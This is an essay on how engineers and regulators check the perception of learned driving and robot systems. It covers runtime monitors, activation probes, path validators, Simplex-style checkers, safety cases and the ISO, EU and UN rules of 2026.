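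But an unfamiliar input is an imperfect sign of error. A network may handle its first purple lorry correctly and then miss an ordinary pedestrian in good light. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors of this kind on a simulated robot arm. The monitors scored 0.88 and 0.87 at separating failed runs from successful ones on familiar tasks, but 0.67 and 0.66 on new tasks, presumably because successful runs looked unfamiliar too.

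*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that a monitor should detect gradual shifts across many inputs as well as individual unusual inputs. For example, a month of foggy frames may mean that the training data no longer represents the fleet's operating conditions, even though a single foggy frame may mean little. The review treats out-of-distribution detection as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, data flow and model outputs.

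### Disagreement between sensors and between frames

Suppose a bump turns a car's camera by one degree. At 50 metres, the camera places a pedestrian 0.87 metres to one side of where the lidar places her. Each sensor's data looks normal by itself, but comparing the two reveals the fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends such comparisons for calibration faults. For software faults, which often produce missing, stale or empty frames, it recommends checking timestamps and the order of frames.

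These checks require the positions of the sensors on the car, the arrival time of each reading and limits on how fast real objects can move. They cannot detect an error that every source shares. For instance, a pedestrian missing from every frame doesn't violate any rule about how objects change between frames.

Voting has the same weakness. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares several perception models inside a safe zone and accepts the majority result. If three detectors each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians independently, at least two will miss the same pedestrian about 0.03 per cent of the time. But detectors that all learned from images without wheelchair users may all miss the same person, and the monitor would then accept the error.

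Using different kinds of sensor helps, but their errors can also coincide. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) allows for this by assuming only approximate independence:

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(first misses) × P(second misses)

Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. With c = 1, both miss it at most once in 100 million. If thick fog blinds both in one encounter in 100,000, c has to be at least 1,000. The paper points out that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both sensors.

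### Reading alarms from activations

A monitor can also look for signs of failure in the network's activations. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried this with CenterPoint, a network that finds objects in lidar scans. They counted a frame as an error if CenterPoint missed one or more road users in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. A road user was missed if CenterPoint failed to place it within 3 metres of its true position. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 were errors.

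The monitor summarises each channel of activations with five statistics, including the average and maximum, and passes the summaries from four successive frames to a small network. The best version scored 0.704, while a version that used one frame at a time scored 0.686. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, worse than chance. The researchers suggest this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which makes a high maximum confidence more likely.

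When the monitor was set to catch 95 per cent of the frames with errors, it also raised an alarm on 76 per cent of the good ones. On the test set, that is about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so an alarm raises the chance that the detector has missed someone from 15 per cent to only 18 per cent. At a stricter setting, the monitor caught half the errors and gave false alarms on 24 per cent of good frames. An alarm also does not show where the missed object is. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, not as a safety guarantee by itself.

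Bhardwaj and colleagues had more success with a robot arm by monitoring the progress of the task. They trained a linear probe on the activations of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to estimate how much of the task remained. Labels came free from successful demonstrations, since a run of T steps has a share 1 − t/T left at step t. The monitor's score is

(share remaining according to the probe) − (share remaining in an average successful run)

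If successful runs take 200 steps on average, 40 per cent of the task should remain at step 120. A reading of 65 per cent gives a score of 0.25, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold.

The researchers tested the probe on 600 simulated runs of six tasks, and half of the runs were failures. The table shows the percentage of failures each monitor had caught by different points in the run, at thresholds that gave false alarms on 5 per cent of successful runs. The two SAFE monitors also read activations, but they were trained on both failed and successful runs.

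| Monitor | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three-quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0 | 19 | 54 | 64 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11 | 37 | 59 | 72 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0 | 8 | 41 | 77 |

On average, the progress probe raised its alarm 60 per cent of the way through a failed run. The 60 per cent is measured from the start of the run, so it doesn't show how soon the alarm followed the mistake. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate may also be too high for a robot that rarely fails. If an arm fails once in 100 runs, 10,000 runs would produce about 64 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

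On a real arm, the probe scored 0.87 at detecting failures in stacking blocks but 0.26 in pouring coffee beans, where a few spilled beans take up a tiny part of the image. Its coffee-bean score rose to 0.84 when the researchers left that task out of training. With only 20 runs per task, neither coffee-bean score is very reliable.

The probe needs examples of success but no description of the objects involved. It probably cannot detect a confident mistake. If the arm smoothly puts the wrong mug on the shelf, the model's activations may indicate normal progress throughout.

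### Acting on the riskiest possibility

After an alarm, the robot must still decide what to do. A perception contract can help if engineers invert it to give the true states that could have produced a particular estimate. The braking car's contract lets perception overstate a distance by up to 1.25 metres, so if the estimate is 8 metres, the obstacle is at least 6.75 metres away. A cautious car would act as if the obstacle were at that minimum distance.

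*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, by Miao, Darir and Mitra, applies this idea to simulated cruise control. A car must stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, using two networks to estimate its position from camera images. The researchers trained a third network on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. This network takes an estimate and returns a set of possible true states. The car then acts on the riskiest state in the set, the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane.

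The tests covered 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the camera networks. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. Those 33 runs took 2.8 per cent longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

In the 12 remaining scenarios, the logs showed that the true state was sometimes outside the set, so the car was preparing for the worst of several possibilities that did not include the real one. The method's proof assumes that the set always contains the true state, but on test data the set contained it only 91.2 per cent of the time.

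Such misses do not always cause a failure. Three steering methods were tested on the same roads and in the same weather, and nine of the 12 failures occurred with one method, three with another and none with the third. At a miss rate of 8.8 per cent, the 33 corrected runs probably contained misses too, so some steering methods may recover better from a brief error.

Miao and colleagues correct errors only in variables that the contract includes. The possible states differ in the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's position in its lane. None contains a pedestrian, so the riskiest state cannot make the car brake for one.

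### Checking the planned path

Other monitors check the path the network proposes, without examining how the network chose it. If a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to start braking, and then decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 7.5 + 14.1 = 21.6 metres to stop. The monitor can reject any path that leaves less than this distance to a stationary obstacle. It can also reject turns too sharp for the tyres, or speeds above the limit on the map.

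The last two checks require almost no perception, but the first works only if the monitor's input includes the obstacle. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* offers a proof that a car following the paper's rules is never to blame for an accident, but the proof excludes accidents caused by sensing mistakes. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that monitors of this kind rely on input from a perception system, and proposes adding a separate monitor for perception.

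Enforcing traffic laws requires even more information. For the rule about stopped school buses, a monitor has to determine whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus and whether its stop arm is out.

In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) tested a path monitor in 160 simulated scenarios in which a car or an ambulance ran a red light. The monitor used written traffic rules and the predicted movements of nearby vehicles to score the risk of each path a driving network proposed. If the risk was too high, a conventional planner took over.

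| System | Collisions with vehicles | Collisions with trees or fences |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 48 | 0 |
| Driving network with monitor | 5 | 7 |
| Newer driving network alone | 8 | 0 |

All seven new collisions happened at one junction, where the planner swerved away from the other vehicle along a path too sharp for the car to follow. The monitor prevented three-quarters of collisions when both kinds are counted, but the newer network did better without it.

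The monitor also used information that a real car would not have. It took other vehicles' speeds and lanes, and whether they were ambulances, from the simulator's true state. It took their positions from the driving network it was checking, so if that network had missed the ambulance completely, the monitor would probably have approved the path. Janssen and colleagues considered the design of a separate perception system outside the scope of their research.

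### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses a path monitor on public roads. In its August 2026 post, Waymo describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every trajectory its driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning.

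The two descriptions are compatible if "independent" means that a separate program makes the decision. They don't establish that the layer has separate perception, and the December 2025 post suggests that its perception may not be entirely separate. In it, Waymo says that the objects and road elements its driving model produces allow safety validation on the road, and that the model's decoder also outputs "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on these outputs, it can catch a bad plan based on a correct list of objects, but it may miss any object that the list omits.

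In its posts, Waymo does not specify which sensors the layer uses, which of its limits are fixed formulas or how often it intervenes. These details matter because Waymo argues against end-to-end driving on the grounds that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", as its software chief Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios, and the same objection applies equally to any learned part of the validator.

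The layer also did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes in October and November 2026. A traffic-law check could have stopped them only if it had information that the lanes were closed.

### Giving the checker its own world model

The obvious remedy is to give the supervisor its own perception. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) includes avoiding common causes of failure in its design principles, since one shared fault could disable both the main system and its supervisor. Zoox (2026), in an account of its safety case, describes a collision check that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether a planned path is safe. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, this perception works from raw sensor data and combines geometric algorithms with deep learning.

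The checker then has its own world model, which engineers also have to specify and verify. If it contains a learned pedestrian detector, they face the same missing definition as before. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several such designs and finds that a second world model can reveal faults in the first, provided it does not have the same faults at the same time. It also finds that differences between the two models can trigger needless interventions. One design lets the car drive only where both models show free space. This reduces missed obstacles, but a phantom obstacle in either model is enough to block the road.

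Defenders of separate checkers reply that the second model can be much simpler than the first. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a checker that uses lidar and a hand-written geometric algorithm to detect only whether an obstacle exists, so it needs no definition of a pedestrian. They argue that a car can avoid a collision by detecting which space is occupied, without identifying what occupies it.

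It does have a precise statement of what it can detect. Under stated conditions, the algorithm always finds an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the lidar. Suppose a is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The checker is then certain to find an obstacle half a metre high from 40 metres away. With the same brakes and delay as before, the car can stop within that distance from any speed up to 21.6 metres a second. A person lying in the road might be only 0.3 metres high, which reduces the guaranteed range to 20 metres and the safe speed to 14.3 metres a second. Engineers can calculate all this in advance, which they cannot do for a learned detector.

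Checks on free space and stopping distance cover many of the worst accidents. Bansal and colleagues list four fatal crashes. In three, the car failed to detect a large object in its path, such as a lorry, and the fourth is the Tempe crash. But many hazards do not occupy the space ahead. The table shows this for cases in which the main system has also failed.

| Hazard | What the simple model contains | What the car may do |
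|---|---|---|
| School bus stopped in the next lane | An obstacle beside the path | Drive past |
| Flooded road | A level surface, or no lidar returns | Drive into the water |
| Closed lane with gaps between the cones | Enough free space | Drive through |
| Police officer signalling from the roadside | An obstacle beside the path | Carry on |
| Child at the kerb, about to run out | An obstacle beside the path | Keep its speed |
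| Plastic bag in the lane | An obstacle in the path | Make an emergency stop |

The first four resemble events behind Waymo's recent recalls. A checker could cover them with extra variables for stop arms, water depth, lane closures and hand signals, but each added variable would make it more like the system it is checking.

The 2022 checker can only respond with the emergency stop in the last row, which is itself a hazard on a fast road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to make such a checker brake less often. When it rejects a path, it first reports to the main system which limit the path broke and requests another, and it brakes only if the new path also fails. It may also use some of the main system's learned outputs, such as lane lines, to disregard obstacles outside the car's lane.

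Safety standards normally forbid a checker to rely on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane lines are acceptable if the program that finds them and the obstacle detector don't depend on each other, because a fault in one then can't spread to the other. This condition suits a pipeline with separate programs for lanes and obstacles. In an end-to-end network, both outputs may come from the same activations, so a single fault could both remove a pedestrian from the main system's world model and move the lane line that the checker uses to decide whether she is in the way.

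## What regulators and safety standards require

Manufacturers choose their own contracts, proofs and monitors, but a public authority, an independent assessor or an insurer often has to accept the result, depending on the product and the country. Any of them could demand a specification of the robot's internal representation, evidence about how the robot behaves, or a documented argument that it is safe enough. Current rules mostly combine evidence about behaviour with a documented argument. None of the rules in the table requires a manufacturer to state what a network's latent variables mean.

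| Rule or standard | Covers | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Driving functions that can fail without a fault | Hazard analysis and tests of behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Requirements for the network and its data, with an argument |
| UL 4600 | Vehicles without a human driver | A documented argument |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless vehicles in the EU | Tests of behaviour and an audit of the manufacturer |
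| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Driverless vehicles internationally | A documented argument, tests and monitoring |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU, including robots | Outside assessment and records of safety decisions |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Named safety functions with a set reliability |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Requirements for data and operating conditions |

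### One branch of a safety case

The documented argument is usually called a safety case. According to the *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, it contains evidence about the vehicles, the safety analysis, the tests and the manufacturer's safety management. It must also explain how the evidence as a whole supports the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Without that explanation, an assessor could have thousands of test results but be unable to tell whether they cover the right situations.

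*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works out one branch for a car that drives in Britain in daylight. The top claim is that the car stops at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. For this to hold, the detector must find every pedestrian on the crossing, or within a metre of it, when the car is 50 metres away. It must place each one within 50 centimetres of the true position and may miss each in at most one frame in five. These misses are acceptable because the next program in the pipeline ignores changes that last a single frame.

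The 50 metres is based on a speed of 60 kilometres an hour and comfortable braking that slows the car by 20 kilometres an hour each second. At that rate, the car would stop in only 25 metres. The other 25 would give it 1.5 seconds to react, but the paper does not mention a delay. An assessor can find a gap like this only because the paper includes the reasoning.

They then derived 14 requirements for the data and compared them with JAAD, a public set of driving videos. The table shows the branch from the top claim to some of the evidence.

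| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops if a pedestrian is crossing | Everything below | Not yet supported |
| The detector finds pedestrians from 50 metres | Miss rates on test images | 29% on average, 47% for the smallest pedestrians counted |
| The data include the types of crossing found in Britain | Recording locations | Not met: only North America and Eastern Europe |
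| The data include the people who use those crossings | The images | Not met: nobody with a disability or an umbrella |
| The data include pedestrians far enough away | The images | Not met: most are very close |
| Each labelled box contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large | Labelling records | Unknown |

The miss rates cover only people at least 50 pixels tall, so they may leave out the pedestrians who matter most. If the camera's 1,280 pixels span 50 degrees, someone 1.7 metres tall appears about 47 pixels tall at 50 metres. The test would then exclude many of the people the car has to detect at that distance.

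It was also still hard to specify what a pedestrian is after the branch was written. Five of the 14 data requirements call for a "sufficient range" of something, such as weather or types of pedestrian, without giving a number.

The branch works because the detector outputs boxes that can be compared with labels. An end-to-end network may have no such boxes, so its manufacturer would have to support the top claim directly with driving tests, or add a readable output and show that the car's braking depends on it.

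### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such faults, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. Engineers who follow it look for these triggering conditions, test the car in known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to learned components. Developers derive the network's requirements from the vehicle's requirements, specify the data, and argue that the network meets its requirements, much as Gauerhof and colleagues did.

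According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient for self-driving cars, and UL 4600 and ISO 5083 help to fill the gap. UL 4600, an American standard, lists topics that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no driving test or pass mark. It also requires indicators that show whether the safety case's claims still hold in use. Suppose a manufacturer claims that perception misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and road data show that it misses three. The manufacturer then has to revise the case or the car, even if nobody has been hurt.

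### European approval and its extended laboratory

In ordinary type approval, an authority tests a sample of a product, such as a headlamp, against fixed limits and then lets the manufacturer sell identical copies. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that this method cannot certify automated driving, because nobody can fully inspect or verify a car's real-world behaviour in a laboratory. The paper examines EU Regulation 2022/1426, Europe's first type-approval framework for automated driving systems.

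Eriksson builds on Jenna Burrell's three reasons why an algorithm can be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, its readers lack the skills to understand it, or machine learning has made it too complex to follow. He adds a fourth, the car's interactions with an open environment. Even a car with a fully readable program would be partly opaque in this way, because its behavior also depends on what other road users do.

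The regulation addresses this uncertainty by restricting each approval to an operational design domain and by testing the whole car in traffic scenarios instead of inspecting how its components work. Road tests and surveillance after approval then continue the assessment. Eriksson concludes that approval never settles the uncertainty, and that authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the cars are in use. In his view, this makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment.

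Some of that monitoring is hard to avoid. The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to support this figure with 95 per cent confidence from driving alone. That would take 3,000 cars almost three years at ten hours a day, so the first approval has to rest mainly on scenarios, simulation and argument.

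### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations (WP.29) adopted rules for driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules take the form of two instruments because countries belong to two different treaties. Under Global Technical Regulation No. 26, each country starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

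GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists manufacturers' main duties, which are to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor their vehicles in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, similarly found no numerical performance limits and no required technology in an early draft. A car that builds a list of objects and a car that goes straight from pixels to steering could therefore both qualify.

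Even so, the drafters had trouble defining what a car must recognise. In May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user", which would have included a hen at the roadside. Other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. The group postponed the question to a later meeting.

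The rules are still changing, and the drafting group expects to deliver its final proposed amendments by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs), which would address the danger of many cars making the same mistake at once. An updated network can also behave differently from the one an authority approved. In *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024), WP.29 recommended that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions without further certification.

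The United States has no equivalent approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order or oversee recalls later. In July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Tesla's application in Europe

The UN rules do not cover assisted driving, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes, so they do not settle Europe's dispute over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving, controls the car while a human driver supervises. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for the Netherlands in April 2026. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, according to Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*.

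Dagens PS also describes emails between officials that Reuters obtained. A Swedish official was surprised that Tesla's system could exceed speed limits. A Finnish official asked whether Tesla was really offering hands-free driving at 80 kilometres an hour on icy roads, and officials also wondered how the system would handle elk. A Danish official was impressed by its performance in Copenhagen's rush hour. The Copenhagen drive is useful evidence of how the system handles city traffic, but weak evidence of how it would handle elk on icy roads. To show that it can handle those conditions, Tesla would need test results from similar roads or a good reason to expect perception to work there.

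Speeding was easier to regulate. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the permitted margin over the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent. On a road with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, this lowers the car's highest permitted speed from 75 to 55. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second squared, the braking distance falls from 27 to 15 metres. RDW could require this without knowing what the network represents, but no equally simple rule would show whether the network recognises an elk.

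The evidence behind the approval is not public. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. Outside researchers therefore cannot check the safety argument for mistakes, although a company has reasons to protect its designs. The sleeping drivers also matter, because a supervised system depends on a person noticing when perception fails. A US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works.

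The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee could decide in private, based on one national approval, to allow hands-off driving. But Germany's transport minister supports fast approval across the EU, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). The committee may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

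### Factory robots and aircraft

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour". A learned camera system that stops a robot arm when a hand comes close would need this assessment if it counts as self-evolving. If the network only helps the arm pick up mugs and a separate light curtain stops the arm, the network performs no safety function and avoids this requirement. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep learned perception out of safety functions. It is less clear whether a network whose weights do not change after sale counts as self-evolving.

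The regulation also requires such machines to stay within their defined task and space. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and manufacturers must ensure the records are kept for a year. These records are closer to a log of the world model than what most driving rules require, but they need not show what the network represented.

ISO 10218:2025, the revised standard for industrial robots, relies on named safety functions with a specified reliability. One such function keeps the arm far enough from people to stop in time. In simplified form, the required distance is

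S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + B + Z

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the arm, t_r is the reaction time, t_s the stopping time, B the distance the arm travels while stopping, and Z the uncertainty in their positions. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm moving at 1 metre a second. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to stop, B is 0.15 metres. With an uncertainty of 0.1 metres, the distance must be at least 0.99 metres. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.5 metres, it would have to be 1.39.

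Z is a limit on the error of one explicit variable, much like a perception contract. An engineer can take it from the data sheet of a certified laser scanner, but for a learned detector, somebody would first have to establish it. Z also does not cover a person whom the detector misses completely, because there is then no position estimate for it to apply to.

Aviation guidance specifies the conditions of learning in the most detail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning concept paper in March 2024. Under this guidance, applicants should state the learned component's operating parameters, such as light and weather, and their ranges, set requirements for the data, and show that the data cover those ranges. The guidance also covers explainability and the recording of operational data, so that investigators can examine behaviour afterwards.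 In November 2025 EASA turned this work into a formal rulemaking proposal and took comments until February 2026.

Even when each parameter is within its specified range, some combinations can still make perception fail, as certain combinations of brightness and sun angle did in the landing study by Li and colleagues. Separate ranges for brightness and sun angle could exclude those combinations only by excluding safe conditions too.

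### Whether to require readable outputs or logs

Supporters of behavioural rules value them because they don't favour any technology, a quality Siddartha Khastgir praised in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A law that required an object list would have excluded high-scoring systems such as DrivoR. It might also have accepted readable outputs that do not control the car, such as comma.ai's lane lines. Behavioural tests measure whether the car hits people, which is what those outside it care about.

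Critics answer that the tests sample too few situations, and that two networks with equal scores can fail in different ways. Human driving tests are short too, but an examiner can assume that a learner who recognises a pedestrian in a red coat will also recognise one in a mascot costume, which is not a safe assumption about a network. Untested situations then occur on public roads, among people who did not agree to take part. Supporters can reply that new human drivers also gain most of their experience there, and that Waymo's low rate of injury crashes suggests careful deployment can work. Waymo's record covers only its own cars in selected cities, so it is limited support for approving other systems.

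A legal requirement for readable outputs would be justified if they helped predict or prevent harm beyond what driving tests reveal. Regulators could check this by measuring the perception errors of several systems before approval, then seeing whether, among systems with equal driving scores, those with more errors have more incidents per mile. They could also ask manufacturers to test whether the planned path depends on the outputs and how much producing them reduces performance. A requirement would be hard to justify if the outputs didn't help predict incidents, or if systems without them were just as safe.

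The case for requiring logs is already stronger, because recording does not restrict how a manufacturer designs the network. Investigators of a crash involving an end-to-end car need a recording complete enough to rerun the network's decision, not just a log of engagement times and driving commands. Regulators could require such recordings for serious crashes in a trial period and count how often a rerun reproduces the car's action and identifies a cause. If reruns often did both, regulators could make the requirement permanent without also requiring an object list. A low success rate would be evidence for requiring readable outputs as well. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* proposes an EU agency that would collect data on automated and assisted driving, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings. Such an agency could run the trial.
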